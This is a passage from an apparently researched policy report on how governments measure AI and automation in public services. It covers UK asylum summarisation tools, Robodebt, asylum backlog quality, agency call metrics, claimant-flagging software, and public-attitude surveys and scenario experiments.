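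It would also help to know where the 23 minutes came from. Caseworkers must read all the evidence before deciding a claim, as the Home Office minister Alex Norris (2026) told Parliament in the written answer *Asylum*. Some caseworkers in the pilot described the summary as a refresher, but any who skimmed the transcript because they had the summary could have missed a fact it left out.

The evaluators asked caseworkers in interviews whether the summaries had influenced their decisions. None felt that they had, though people may not be able to tell. The summaries gave no references to the transcript, because the designers wanted to keep the pilot simple. A caseworker who doubted a sentence had to search the transcript for its source.

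### After the rollout

The department gave the search tool to all asylum caseworkers from July 2025 and the summariser from April 2026. That April an MP asked about error rates, and Norris answered with the pilot's figures of 9% and 23%. In another answer, Norris said the department's analysts planned further evaluations.

Newer figures have come out through parliamentary questions, ministers' letters and freedom of information requests. According to EIN's *Open Rights Group raises concerns over Home Office AI asylum tools*, Home Office specialists sampled 203 summaries after the rollout, and 22% failed a first assessment. The specialists looked at 56 summaries in a second stage and failed 30, or 15% of the original sample.

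Both percentages are higher than the pilot's 9%. The gap between 9% and 22% is too large for chance to explain in a random sample of 203, but the specialists may have applied a stricter standard, and the Open Rights Group could not establish exactly what counted as a failure. The group campaigns against the use of AI in immigration decisions, which is more reason to question its interpretation than its figures, because the figures come from the department's own testing.

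The drop in checking is clearer than any change in the error rate. In the pilot, specialists read every summary before a caseworker could use it. The Open Rights Group's *The Use of ChatGPT in Asylum Decisions* estimates that they checked about 0.3% of summaries between April and July 2026. Norris told Parliament in April that specialist testing of the search tool was continuing, but by August another minister, Anna Turley, confirmed that it had stopped, EIN reports. The department still runs its ordinary quality checks on interviews and decisions, and caseworkers can report problems to a dedicated inbox, though only those they notice.

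The expected gains in speed are hard to see in the department's overall figures. The Open Rights Group calculated that the monthly number of initial asylum decisions since April 2026 was about 42% lower than in the same period of 2025, and that the average time from interview to decision was 29% longer. Staffing, policy and the mix of claims can all affect these figures, so they don't show that the tools slowed decisions, and caseworkers might have decided even fewer claims without the tools. Saving staff time shortens applicants' waits only if the department uses that time to decide claims sooner, and the pilots did not measure waiting times.

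### What applicants know about the tools

Applicants are well placed to spot mistakes in summaries of their own interviews, but they can't see or correct the summaries, according to *AI in Asylum Decisions* (Alsherif and Deen, 2026), a briefing by an Open Rights Group campaigner and a contributor from SOAS University of London. Norris told Parliament in April 2026 that the department releases no details of its processes or tools to asylum claimants, and that this "has not changed with the incorporation of AI elements into caseworking".

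In their legal opinion, the barristers consider this likely to be unlawful. According to EIN's *Legal opinion argues Home Office's use of AI in determining asylum claims*, they argue that fairness at common law gives applicants a right to know that the department is using AI and how, and to receive the output. They also argue that the Home Office may be failing in its duty under English law to find out what it reasonably needs to know before it acts. The barristers think that this could include the tools' accuracy, their effect on decisions, the risk of discrimination, and whether something other than AI would save as much time. If a court agreed, departments would have a legal reason to measure more than time saved. However, the opinion is advice to a campaigning client and does not bind the Home Office.

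The secrecy also limits what the department can learn. An applicant who doesn't know that a summary exists can't complain about it, so the department couldn't judge its quality from a low number of complaints. A lawyer challenging a refusal may see that the caseworker overlooked a fact but not know that the summary had left it out.

Outsiders have little other information about the tools. The Home Office says it has completed equality impact assessments for both, but Alsherif and Deen report that it has not published them, and that neither tool appears in the public register that Sargeant searched. They also criticise the department for not following the government's *AI Playbook*, its guidance on using AI safely. Norris replied, correctly, that the pilots predated the guidance, but it appeared in February 2025, before either tool was fully rolled out.

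An independent inspection may follow. Bot Mutiny's *Home Office's OpenAI-Based Asylum Tools May Face UK Watchdog Probe, WIRED Reports* (2026) relays a report that the borders inspector has asked the Open Rights Group for information while choosing next year's inspection topics. The inspector would not confirm the topics under consideration. The Home Office said it had already committed to publishing updated evaluations.

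### Time saved and work done

The asylum pilots at least compared two groups of caseworkers. Many other evaluations ask staff how much time they think they have saved. An evaluation by Britain's Department for Business and Trade shows why such estimates can mislead. It studied staff who used Microsoft's M365 Copilot, a general office assistant, between October and December 2024. According to Sargeant, the evaluators combined diaries from 300 people with 19 interviews, 11 observed work sessions and Microsoft's usage data.

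After adjusting for output nobody used and tasks people did only because they had the tool, the evaluators estimated that the tool saved an average of 1.3 hours for each written document and 0.7 hours for each meeting that staff transcribed or summarised. Scheduling took 0.6 hours longer with the tool, and making images 0.5 hours longer. Staff in legal and policy roles found the tool of little use for their core work. One of them explained that with legal text "it's important that every word is right".

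The evaluators found no evidence that these savings made the department more productive. Staff without the tool had not noticed any improvement in colleagues who had it. Observed sessions matched the diaries on summarising and drafting emails, but not consistently on data analysis or presentations. The diary response rate was only 32%, so the study could have missed a real gain. Staff may also have spent the saved time on work that nobody counted, or on correcting what the tool produced.

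Interviews in social care suggest that extra work can use up the time AI saves. *Scribe and Prejudice?* (Bruff and Groves, 2026) is a study of AI transcription tools, mostly Magic Notes and Copilot, for the Ada Lovelace Institute, which researches the social effects of AI. It draws on interviews with 39 social workers and senior staff in 17 English and Scottish local authorities. Almost all the social workers reported benefits, and some said the tools had halved their workload. Others said managers had come to expect more, so assessments grew longer and took up the time saved. Longer assessments could help people by describing their needs better, or they could just be more paperwork.

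In the same interviews, staff described errors that a time log wouldn't record. One AI-written record contained invented references to suicidal thoughts. Tools also mistranscribed people with accents or dialects, put irrelevant material into children's files, and used colder, more clinical language than social workers would choose. These individual accounts don't show how often such errors happen, but the errors could matter a great deal to the person described, because social care records can influence who qualifies for support and what a court decides. Bruff and Groves found that local evaluations focused on efficiency and paid less attention to the people receiving care, though their own interviews were also with staff.

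Checking for such errors takes time. In the Hertfordshire police pilot, officers had to correct invented details and weak storytelling in AI-written witness statements, which used up any time the tool had saved. The evaluation commissioned by the vendor of Magic Notes reports that social workers submitted assessments two to three and a half days sooner. People waiting for care would welcome that if it holds up, but the figures come from staff reports and the evaluation had no comparison group.

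### Measuring what happens to people

Some organisations have collected better evidence. Justice Connect, an Australian charity, uses software called Smart Assist to send requests for free legal help to the right team. In 2021 Mistica and colleagues tested how well it classified requests from different groups, using a score from 0 to 1 that rises as the software makes fewer wrong matches and misses fewer correct ones. Sargeant reports scores of 0.671 overall, 0.638 for Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people, and 0.540 for older people.

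The gap was widest in requests about employment and volunteering, where the software seemed to work best. It scored 0.913 overall but only 0.571 for older people. The test measured classification, not what happened to people whose requests went to the wrong team, but it showed that older people's requests needed closer attention. Sargeant found no UK study that broke down a tool's performance in this way.

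British courts already hold some of the data such a study would need. An evaluation of their digital services, which did not involve AI, found that ethnic minority applicants for probate (the legal authority to deal with a dead person's estate) waited longer than white applicants and had their applications halted by officials more often. The courts service could make the same comparison before and after introducing an AI tool.

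The gap in the evidence doesn't prove that these tools harm people. The Home Office's quality check found no sign of harm, though it could have missed a moderate effect. AI can improve legal work as well as speed it up. In a randomised trial with 137 American law students, Schwarcz and colleagues found that each of two AI tools improved quality on at least four of six tasks, although users of one occasionally cited cases that did not exist. People who distrust the present system may prefer a process with more AI, but Sargeant also reports British experiments in which members of the public rated AI-assisted tribunals as less fair.

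Sargeant's map contains one evaluation in progress, of Housing Helper, a chatbot that advises people on housing problems and drafts letters for them. Researchers from King's College London are evaluating it in a randomised trial with Southwark Council, the Centre for Homelessness Impact and the chatbot's developer, and expect results in spring 2027.

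## Inquiries and audits of services whose figures looked good

If nobody tracks what happens to claimants while a system is in use, outsiders may have to find out later. Royal commissions, inspectors, auditors and courts have done this for several large public services that reported good figures. Some of those services used AI and others simple automation, but one of the largest relied mostly on staff working faster.

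### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, Australia's Department of Human Services ran a scheme, widely known as Robodebt, to find and recover welfare overpayments. A public inquiry into it, the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023), made 57 recommendations.

Ministers judged the scheme by the money it would save. It was the main part of a May 2015 budget package that they expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years. *RoboDebt Royal Commission Findings* (2023), which reproduces much of the Commission's overview, traces that figure to 866,857 cases the department had found, over three financial years, where a person's declared income didn't match the tax office's records. Staff had previously reviewed about 20,000 such cases a year, choosing those most likely to involve a large overpayment. They read the file, contacted the person and, if necessary, asked the employer for details. To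 review hundreds of thousands of cases cheaply, the department had to do without most of that work.

The department's software used averaging instead of finding out what people had earned each fortnight. The law based benefits on fortnightly earnings, but the tax records gave a total for a longer period, often a whole year. If a person didn't reply, or couldn't explain the mismatch, the software spread the total evenly across the fortnights. Where the average was above the amount the person could earn without losing benefit, the department assumed it had overpaid them.

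Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, then loses the job and claims benefit for the other half, correctly declaring no income. Averaging the year's earnings assigns A$500 to every fortnight. If benefit falls by 50 cents for each dollar above A$150 (a rule invented for this example), the student seems to have been overpaid A$175 in each of the 13 fortnights on benefit. Although the student owes nothing, the calculation produces a debt of A$2,275, to which the department could add a 10% penalty.

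The department had good reason to expect such errors. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) records an internal analysis from 2014, in which just over 95% of debts calculated by averaging differed from the amount staff calculated by hand. The method hardly ever produced the right amount, though some differences may have been small, and the figure doesn't mean that 95% of people owed nothing. Lawyers at the Department of Social Services also warned in 2014 that averaging might conflict with the law. The proposal to Cabinet didn't mention averaging and falsely said that the way overpayments were calculated wouldn't change.

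Pilots in 2015 gave another warning when about 60% of the people involved did not respond. Some debts went back years, and people had moved or stopped checking their online accounts. When people did not respond, the department used averaging. By late January 2017, the department had used averaging to raise debts against 99,404 people, or 76% of those who had gone through the first online version. It had deliberately left the compliance team's telephone number off its letters, so that people would have to respond online.

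Officials could still point out in the scheme's defence that about 80% of the letters sent in the second half of 2016 had ended in a debt. Critics described the other 20% as an error rate. Both sides treated a debt on the department's books as money that somebody owed. But the software could raise a debt against anyone who didn't reply, so a high percentage might mean that the department had found many overpayments, or that it had sent many letters to old addresses.

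The people who received these demands had to look for payslips up to five years old, although the department had told them on its website to keep payslips for six months. Some first heard of the debt from a debt collector. The Commission wrote that "people were traumatised on the off-chance they might owe money." By July 2017 the minister knew that at least two people had died by suicide and that their families considered the scheme a factor. *Accountability and justice*, a report that called for the Royal Commission, adds that the scheme left many people less willing to trust or deal with government services.

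Newspapers and social media were full of reports of wrong debts by January 2017, but the scheme lasted almost three more years. Colleen Taylor, a compliance officer, raised concerns with her managers in 2016 and then wrote to the head of the department, who did not engage with them. The Commonwealth Ombudsman investigated, but the two departments misled his office, and he reported in April 2017 that the system raised accurate debts based on the information available. Ministers then cited his report as proof that the scheme was sound. Tribunal members ruled in several cases that averaging alone could not prove a debt, but the department corrected only those cases and carried on with the others. Few people could learn from the rulings because the tribunal didn't publish them.

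In 2017 the minister also added a manual step before any averaging, but staff applied the same rule, so the scheme became no more accurate. Over the next three financial years, the department still used averaging in roughly 52% to 66% of its debt calculations.

Two court cases brought by recipients ended the practice in 2019. The government later refunded A$746 million to about 381,000 people and wrote off debts of A$1.751 billion. The write-off alone was larger than the savings ministers had promised for the whole package, and the government also had to pay for extra staff, consultants, litigation and inquiries. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme devoted a chapter to these costs and to the "unreality" of the projected savings.

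Robodebt involved no AI, and its central calculation was a division, but several of the Commission's recommendations would apply equally to more advanced systems. It recommended that agencies design processes around recipients, document the assumptions behind expected savings, give people a clear way to seek review, and let independent experts examine the rules that software applies.

The agency that ran the scheme, now called Services Australia, has boasted of processing 1.3 million claims for JobSeeker, an unemployment payment, in 55 days. Those were new claims, separate from the scheme, so the figure doesn't measure whether the scheme's debts were accurate.

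### Britain's asylum backlog

In January 2024 the Home Office announced that it had met the prime minister's pledge to clear the "legacy" backlog of older asylum claims awaiting a first decision. The Independent Chief Inspector of Borders and Immigration's *An inspection of asylum casework* (2026) confirms that the department had reduced this backlog by 82% between June 2022 and November 2023. But the pledge covered only the older claims, and 97,787 cases still needed a first decision at the end of 2023. By October 2025 that number had fallen to about 58,500.

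Applicants had strong reasons to want faster decisions. The National Audit Office's *An analysis of the asylum system* (2025) describes the uncertainty and hardship of long waits, during which people are largely unable to work. Supporting people in the asylum system also cost taxpayers £4.0 billion in 2024-25, and the auditors blame delays and backlogs for the high cost.

To decide more claims, the Home Office recruited over 800 decision makers between the beginning of 2023 and that September. It did not test whether they had the skills to analyse evidence or write decisions. It also introduced a standard two-hour interview. More than 80% of the decision makers who answered the inspectors' survey thought this was too short, and over half of interviews in the six months to November 2025 lasted more than two hours. The Home Office replied that staff could have more time where necessary and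 that the average interview lasted two hours and one minute.

Inspectors read 102 case files and found that some decision makers asked applicants to keep their answers short and failed to explore important facts. An asylum claim often depends on the applicant's account of what happened to them, so a hurried interview can keep them from being heard and lead to the wrong decision.

The department grades its decisions from QS1 to QS4, and the lower two grades indicate significant or "fail" errors. It wants at least 75% of decisions to receive one of the upper two grades, but none of its main decision-making units had met that target for some years. Estimates of the shortfall vary between checks.

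| Check | Period | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Home Office's analysis of its quality scores | 12 months to October 2025 | 62% in the upper two grades |
| Inspectors' calculation for the main adult units | 12 months to October 2025 | 54% in the upper two grades |
| Figure in the National Audit Office's report, as EIN quotes it | 12 months to May 2025 | 42% had significant or fail errors |
| Home Office review of decisions to grant asylum | August and September 2025 | 37 of 47 had insufficient evidence |

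The inspectors couldn't reconcile their 54% with the department's 62%, but both are well below the target. The review of grants was small, but it shows that hurried decisions can also favour applicants. The inspectors considered the 37 decisions likely to be incorrect, though some of those applicants may still have qualified for asylum, because the important facts missed in an interview can include ones that support a claim.

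The quality scores are uncertain. Senior caseworkers recheck some of the assessments that produce them, and found only 38% of the assessments of decisions satisfactory in the year to October 2025. The Home Office was also planning to relabel decisions in the lower two grades, which it had counted as unsatisfactory, as "correct decisions with errors" in its public reporting. The department presented this as improving transparency, but it would increase the share of decisions counted as correct without improving any of them.

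It is harder to say how much of this the 2023 drive caused. Most of the quality figures date from 2025, and the inspectorate had already found in 2020 that quality came second to productivity. Staff turnover was also high, with decision makers typically leaving after about 11 months. The drive probably made an existing problem worse. In the inspectors' survey, 84% of decision makers believed that senior managers put quantity first, and in July 2025 the department raised its productivity targets while no main unit was meeting its quality target. The National Audit Office similarly judged that faster processing has sometimes reduced decision quality.

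Some of the queue also moved to the appeals tribunal. According to the National Audit Office's *Four critical requirements needed for a fair efficient asylum system*, appeals rose as people refused during the backlog clearance challenged their decisions. By March 2025 the tribunal had 73,000 open cases about asylum, protection and human rights, almost five times as many as in 2019-20. The Ministry of Justice later told Parliament's Public Accounts Committee that about 70,000 people were waiting for an appeal decision, up from 27,000 in April 2024, and that an appeal took around 60 weeks, EIN reports. While the appeals queue grew by about 43,000, the queue for first decisions fell by about 39,000 over a roughly similar period. These are not all the same people, but anyone who looked only at the queue for first decisions would have overestimated the progress.

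As with the reviews at VA, the rise in appeals is only weak evidence that decisions got worse. Home Office data suggest that 68% of people refused in 2024-25 appealed, though the department warns that the figure may change. The inspectors did not examine how far poor decisions were adding to the tribunal's work. A decision also doesn't necessarily settle a person's position. The National Audit Office followed a sample of 5,000 people who claimed asylum in January 2023. Of these, 41% still had an open claim but were not waiting for an appeal or for the Home Office to consider new evidence. Many refused applicants cannot be returned because they have no identity documents or their country won't cooperate.

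The inspectorate found these problems in its regular examination of asylum casework, which focused on quality this time partly because the then home secretary had expressed concern about it. AI contributed little to them, since the department piloted its AI summary and search tools only after the drive. The auditors recommend that the government publish a balanced set of indicators covering outcomes, quality and efficiency.

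### American telephone lines

US agencies publish figures for how well they answer the telephone, and small differences in the calculation can matter a great deal. The Social Security Administration reports an average speed of answer, which is the average wait for callers who get through, so it excludes people who give up. The Internal Revenue Service (IRS), the federal tax agency, reports a "level of service", which is roughly the share of callers seeking to speak to an employee who get to do so. It leaves out many people who hang up during the opening menus or are routed to a recording.

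Suppose 100,000 people call an agency. The menus send 40,000 of them to recordings or lose them, 60,000 join the queue for an employee, and 48,000 get through. The level of service, which counts only callers who join the queue, is 80%, although only 48% of all callers speak to an employee. If the agency changes its menus so that 10,000 of the people who would have given up in the queue never join it, the level of service rises to 96%, although still only 48,000 people get through.

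Callbacks can distort the average wait in a similar way. Suppose half of the 48,000 wait 20 minutes on hold and the other half accept a callback that comes 90 minutes later. If the agency counts callbacks as no wait, its average is 10 minutes. If it counts the whole delay, the average is 55. Neither method is obviously right, because a person expecting a callback can get on with other things. But an agency that introduces callbacks and counts them as no wait could report a large improvement without answering anyone sooner.

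The National Taxpayer Advocate, an independent office within the IRS, has long criticised the level of service as a poor guide to what callers experience. The measure has a reasonable purpose, since a recording can settle a simple question and managers need to know whether staff can keep up with the calls that reach them. But it can't show whether callers got a correct answer, which matters more as agencies hand enquiries to software. *Evaluation as Due Process* (Ho, Martin and colleagues, 2025) mentions a New York City chatbot that wrongly told landlords they could reject tenants who pay with federal housing vouchers. Any measure of speed would count that answer as good service if it came quickly.

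Ho and colleagues also argue that other agencies could evaluate chatbots in the same way the IRS learned to evaluate its telephone help line as it added machine assistance. They think US law probably already requires such evaluation, because an agency that adopts AI without evaluating it doesn't know how often it wrongly deprives people of benefits.

### Software that selects claimants for scrutiny

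New Zealand's public accident insurer, the Accident Compensation Corporation (ACC), uses a large language model to find people whose weekly payments it might stop. *ACC's 'fully operational' AI tool is finding claimants for staff to consider* (Bradley, 2026) describes internal documents released under the country's freedom of information law. The tool reads the medical notes and conversation transcripts of people with minor injuries such as sprains. In a trial, clinical advisers recommended suspension in 23.5% of the cases it selected, compared with about 15% of those that staff found by hand. ACC says that humans make every decision, and its own analysis found no unfairness by gender, age or ethnicity, though some age groups were too small to be certain. The higher percentage may mean that the tool is better at finding people who have recovered. It may also partly result from the referral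 process, in which staff had to say why they thought the person's incapacity was not related to the injury. Since June 2026 the tool has flagged more than 2,100 claims, and ACC has not said how those reviews ended.

South Africa automated the vetting for its Social Relief of Distress grant, which pays R370 (about US$23) a month to people with almost no other support. The number of recipients fell from 16 million at the start to 5.6 million in 2022, and the government cut the budget by billions of rand. Wits University's *Governments shouldn’t rely on AI to decide who gets a social grant* (2026) explains that the checks could treat any bank deposit as income, including a loan or money received for someone else. People could apply and appeal only online. In January 2025, in a case brought by a think tank and a campaign group, the High Court found the rules authorising these checks unconstitutional.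 The Supreme Court of Appeal was due to hear the government's appeal in August 2026. The fall in recipients doesn't show how many eligible people went without the grant, but the government had estimated that about 18.3 million people were in the target group.

Ho and colleagues report that Michigan's automated system for detecting unemployment insurance fraud accused nearly 40,000 applicants and was wrong 93% of the time.

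### Software that looks for mistakes in decisions

The US Social Security Administration has used similar technology to check its own work. From 2008 to 2019, most people who appealed in its disability programme waited over a year, nearly 110,000 applicants died before receiving a final decision, and results varied widely from judge to judge. *Artificial Intelligence for Adjudication* (Glaze, Ho and colleagues, 2022) describes how the agency's appeals office responded.

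The office first defined a good decision as one that is factually accurate, procedurally adequate, supported by the record and consistent with policy. It mapped about 2,000 types of decision and gave its staff a structured form for recording their reasons. The resulting data showed which errors were common and where. Nearly all the errors were inadvertent, and they probably came from shortcuts that usually led to an acceptable decision. The office used the data to rewrite unclear guidance and train staff.

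It then supported the development of Insight, software that checks a draft decision for roughly 30 possible problems. For example, if the draft cites a rule that applies only to people of a certain age, Insight can compare the rule with the claimant's date of birth. Staff see an alert and decide what to do. Hearing offices can use Insight to correct a decision before the claimant receives it, and appeals staff use it to find errors in decisions already sent out.

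The office pursued productivity as well as quality. It set numerical targets and raised the number of cases completed per employee from 94 in 2009 to 161 in 2017. It used some of the freed capacity for quality work, including longer-term analysis by about 6% of its staff. In terms of Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model, it used part of the gain for things its main indicator didn't cover.

The agency also used predictions to reorder its queue. One model estimated each claimant's chance of winning benefits, so that staff could take the most likely cases earlier. It was not very accurate, and picked out about 10% of cases when only 2.5% to 3% normally ended in a fully favourable decision. But staff didn't see the predictions, and a mistake meant only that one claim came up early and others were somewhat delayed. When ACC's tool makes a mistake, an injured person has to go through a review that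 could stop their income. So two tools with the same error rate can do very different amounts of harm, depending on what the agency does with the people they select.

The evidence that Insight improves decisions is encouraging but limited. In the agency's internal studies, its use was associated with better work and more efficient processing. Most staff who tried an early version found its feedback accurate, but they had volunteered and may have been unusually careful or keen on the software. Glaze and colleagues acknowledge that there has been little formal evaluation of its effect on accuracy or on how often higher bodies send cases back.

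Insight also works mainly from the text of the decision and some basic case data, so it can detect that a judge skipped a required step but may miss that the judge overlooked a medical record. The office took its definition of quality from law and agency policy, and nobody seems to have asked claimants whether they felt heard.

### Comparing the cases

| Case | Figure that looked good | What the figure left out | How this came to light | Technology |
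|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robodebt | Expected savings; share of letters that ended in a debt | Whether people owed the money | Press reports, court cases, a royal commission | Simple automation |
| UK asylum backlog | Older claims decided | Errors, appeals, people whose claims stayed open | Regular inspections and an audit | Mostly none |
| US telephone lines | Average wait; level of service | Callers who gave up; whether answers were correct | Scrutiny of how agencies calculate the figures | Telephone menus, some automation |
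| New Zealand accident insurance | Share of reviews leading to a recommendation to suspend | Whether the suspensions were right | Released documents and a journalist | Large language model |
| South African grants | Lower spending | Eligible people refused | A court case | Simple automation |
| US disability decisions | Quality problems fixed; cases per employee | Claimants' experience; independent tests of accuracy | Researchers' case study | Fixed rules and machine learning |

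The worst documented harm did not involve the most advanced technology. Robodebt caused harm through simple arithmetic, and the Home Office had quality problems with decisions made by people. In both cases, officials had information about errors but continued to put the headline figure first. A more accurate tool would not have changed that priority, though it might have reduced the number of errors.

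These cases can't show how often good figures conceal bad service, because people rarely hold an inquiry into something that seems to be going well. Suppose 200 of 1,000 public services have sacrificed quality for speed. If one in ten of those and one in a hundred of the rest attract an inquiry, 20 of the 28 inquiries will find the problem. Someone who read only the reports would conclude that 71% of services had it, when the true figure is 20%.

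Inquiries tend to miss cases like Services Australia's more recent record. Australia's Department of Social Services reports that the agency cut its outstanding claims from 1.35 million in February 2024 to about 460,000 in July, and that the average JobSeeker claim time fell from 22 days to six. This may well be a straightforward success for claimants, but it is impossible to tell from these figures alone because they don't include error rates. The Social Security tools have the opposite problem, since researchers chose them as an example of innovation that worked. Vendors and agencies also publicise successes that nobody has checked. Ho and colleagues mention a US state that claimed its AI had taught itself all the eligibility rules and eliminated a massive backlog in a month.

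Regular checks on ordinary cases give a better estimate of how common errors are, because they don't depend on a complaint or a scandal. The United States has figures from such checks for food assistance, which still relies heavily on staff. Ho and colleagues report that in 2023 agencies handled nearly half of all denials improperly or without adequate notice. Many of those applicants may have been ineligible anyway, but the figure shows why an automated system's errors need to be compared with those of the process it replaces.

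## What people say they value: surveys and scenario experiments

An agency can learn from regular checks how often it makes mistakes, but not how much people mind a mistake compared with a long wait or an official who doesn't listen. To find that out, researchers have mostly asked the public, in surveys about government services or in scenario experiments. In surveys about everyday services, people rate speed highly. In most of the experiments, people rate a process as less fair when AI takes over part of the reading, listening or judging, though in some studies the drop is small or absent.

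### Speed and satisfaction with everyday services

The Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), whose members are mostly high-income democracies, surveys people about their public institutions every two years. Its *Drivers of trust over time* (2026) covers the latest round, held mainly in autumn 2025 in 33 member countries and five applicant countries. In most countries people answered online, and the survey firms filled quotas to match the adult population instead of drawing names at random. People who rarely go online are therefore probably under-represented.

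Among people who had used an administrative service in the past year, for instance to get a passport or apply for a benefit, 68% were satisfied with such services overall. The OECD's *Day-to-day interactions with public institutions and their implications for trust* (2026) estimated how much more likely people were to be satisfied overall if they were satisfied with one aspect of their latest experience. The estimates held constant the other aspects, people's backgrounds and whether they supported the government.

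| Aspect of the latest service | Share satisfied with it | Rise in the chance of being satisfied overall |
|---|---|---|
| Speed | 67% | 11 percentage points |
| Ease of getting the service | 71% | 10 points |
| Ease of using the digital service | 68% | 8 points |
| Competence of staff | 72% | 6 to 7 points |
| Courtesy of staff | 74% | 6 to 7 points |
| Clear language and information | 74% | 6 to 7 points |

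This is good evidence that managers aren't the only people who care about speed. But the list of aspects in the OECD's results, where speed ranks first, leaves out most of what a refused claimant would want to complain about, including whether the decision was right, whether officials gave reasons and whether the person could challenge it.

Survey results also depend on the mix of services people used. In a separate OECD survey of ten European Union countries in 2024, 82% of users got what they wanted from the service. Someone who receives a passport has little use for reasons or an appeal, so speed may be a fairly good proxy for what users of that kind of service value. Speed is a worse proxy for disability or asylum claims, where officials refuse many people. Satisfaction in that survey also varied with people's circumstances, and in one country it ranged from 90% among people who had just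 retired to 56% among those who had lost a loved one.

The OECD warns against concluding that faster service would raise satisfaction by the amounts in the table. The factors in its model together explain only about a quarter of the differences in people's overall satisfaction. People may also get used to faster service and expect more, leaving them no more satisfied than before.

The OECD asked about fairness in a separate question on what people expected. Across its member countries, 53% thought an agency would treat their application for a benefit or service fairly, with the highest share, 75%, in Finland. In another OECD survey, on social programmes in 27 countries, 39% expected fair treatment from the office handling their claim, and only 28% expected the process to be simple and quick.

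The OECD's *Trustworthy artificial intelligence in the public sector* (2026) reports that people who are satisfied with administrative services are 5.4 percentage points more likely to trust the civil service, while people who expect fair treatment are 2.4 points more likely to. The second figure may understate the effect of fairness. People who felt fairly treated are probably more satisfied as a result, so the satisfaction figure may include part of that effect.

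Trust in the national government depends much more on how people think the government handles large policy questions, such as whether it uses good evidence, than on their dealings with its offices. A ministry that processes benefit claims faster might therefore increase trust in its officials but have little effect on trust in its ministers.

### What people expect government AI to do

In the 2025 survey the OECD also asked people how confident they were that government agencies using AI would achieve six outcomes.

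| Outcome | Share confident |
|---|---|
| Services better tailored to individual needs | 43% |
| Lower costs | 42% |
| Human oversight and final say in critical areas | 37% |
| Fair and unbiased treatment | 35% |
| Openness about how and where agencies use AI | 34% |
| Protection of personal information | 32% |

Thirty-five percent of people weren't confident about any of the six outcomes. That share was above 40% in some countries, including the United Kingdom. On each outcome, about a quarter gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know.

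The OECD notes that governments have put much of their AI into delivering services, where the public is most optimistic, and takes this as a sign that governments and the public are aligned. That seems too generous, because the question was about what people expected, not what they wanted. Someone who is confident that AI will cut costs but doubts that it will be fair may be worried about that combination. People think governments are more likely to deliver efficiency than fairness, but their answers don't show which of the two they would choose.

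Confidence also varies between groups. Forty percent of people who feel they may face discrimination had no confidence in any of the six outcomes, as did 42% of people with less formal education, compared with 28% of the highly educated. A deployer that looks only at the national average may overestimate how readily the people with most reason to fear a biased tool will accept it.

Some of these views are lightly held. Half of respondents had only a general idea of what AI was, and 40% thought they could explain it to someone else. The best predictor of optimism about government AI was confidence that the government would regulate new technology properly, so people were probably judging their government as much as the technology. When the OECD asked about a specific use of AI in its 2024 survey on social programmes, helping to process and approve applications, 40% thought it would be good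 for users, 25% thought it would not, and 30% were uncertain.

British opinion is more divided. Nesta, an innovation charity, commissioned a survey of more than 2,000 UK adults about AI in areas such as health, transport and social care. Horton (2025) reports in *Public trust in AI for public services remains low, survey warns* that 40% trusted the public sector to use AI responsibly, while 41% believed that AI was dangerous and that the public sector should not use it. The second figure, as Horton words it, combines two beliefs that people can hold separately. A person might think AI is dangerous in benefit decisions and still want the tax office to use it for sorting letters.

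### AI in benefit appeals

Scenario experiments avoid some of this vagueness because everyone in a group reads the same description. Joe Tomlinson and colleagues ran two, with representative samples of the UK public, on the part of Britain's tribunal system that hears welfare benefit appeals. According to Sargeant, the researchers randomly assigned each person to read about either the current process or one in which AI helped with a single task.

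In the first experiment, with 1,186 people, the AI summarised the case file that a judge reads before an appeal. In the second, with 1,242 people, it recorded and summarised the hearing. The AI did not decide the appeal in either scenario.

| Statement about the process | Present process | With AI | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Case files: it ensured fairness (agreed) | 57.9% | 21.7% | −36.2 points |
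| Case files: the judge could make an informed decision (strongly agreed) | 33.3% | 7.5% | −25.8 points |
| Hearing summaries: it ensured fairness (agreed) | 23.3% | 14.5% | −8.8 points |
| Hearing summaries: the judge could make an informed decision (agreed) | 30.4% | 19.0% | −11.4 points |

Ratings also fell on every other topic the researchers measured, including dignity, privacy and transparency. Chance does not plausibly explain these drops. If the groups in each experiment were about equal in size, the margin of error on the fairness results would be roughly five points for case files and four for hearings.

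The difference between the two control groups is harder to explain. Both read about the tribunal as it works now, yet 57.9% of one group and only 23.3% of the other agreed that the process ensured fairness. With around 600 people in each group, a 35-point gap can't be due to chance either. The descriptions may have differed, since one was about a judge preparing from documents and the other about a hearing, or people may think less of the way tribunals handle hearings.

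More likely, the percentages don't all cover the same answers. On informed decisions, Sargeant reports that 33.3% of the first control group "strongly agreed" and 30.4% of the second "agreed". Those shares are close despite the different wording. If the second experiment's figures count only strong agreement, the control groups had similar views, and the 23.3% and the 57.9% are not comparable.

This is a guess from the pattern of the numbers, but it affects the conclusion. In the fairness figures, taken at face value, summarising documents causes a drop about four times as large as summarising hearings does (36 points against 9). In the figures for informed decisions, which on this reading all count strong agreement, the drop appears to be a little over twice as large (26 points against 11).

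Either way, people objected more to the AI that summarised the documents. This is partly understandable, because a judge who works from a summary of the file may never see the page that matters most to the person appealing, but has normally attended any hearing that is summarised. Many respondents who commented saw the tools as shortcuts that didn't fit a judge's role, and as a threat to people's voice and dignity. Some suspected that the government could use the tools to manipulate decisions.

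None of these respondents had taken part in the hearing they rated. Legal Futures' *Impact of AI on people seeking justice "not being measured"* obscures this by contrasting the percentages for "hearings with no AI" with the results when AI summarised the documents, as though researchers had questioned people leaving a tribunal. The experiments are strong evidence that the British public dislikes the idea of AI in benefit appeals, but they don't measure how appellants would feel after a real appeal.

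### Human review of AI notes

Some of the same researchers ran a similar experiment on social care, reported in *What do the public think about artificial intelligence note-taking tools* (Meers, Leishman and colleagues, 2026). They recruited 1,127 carers in England through an online panel and analysed the answers of the 1,102 who passed an attention check. Carers have more direct experience of social care than the general public. About half looked after someone who had been through a needs assessment, in which a social worker finds out what support a person requires, and a tenth had been assessed themselves. The researchers acknowledge that the sample wasn't representative of carers.

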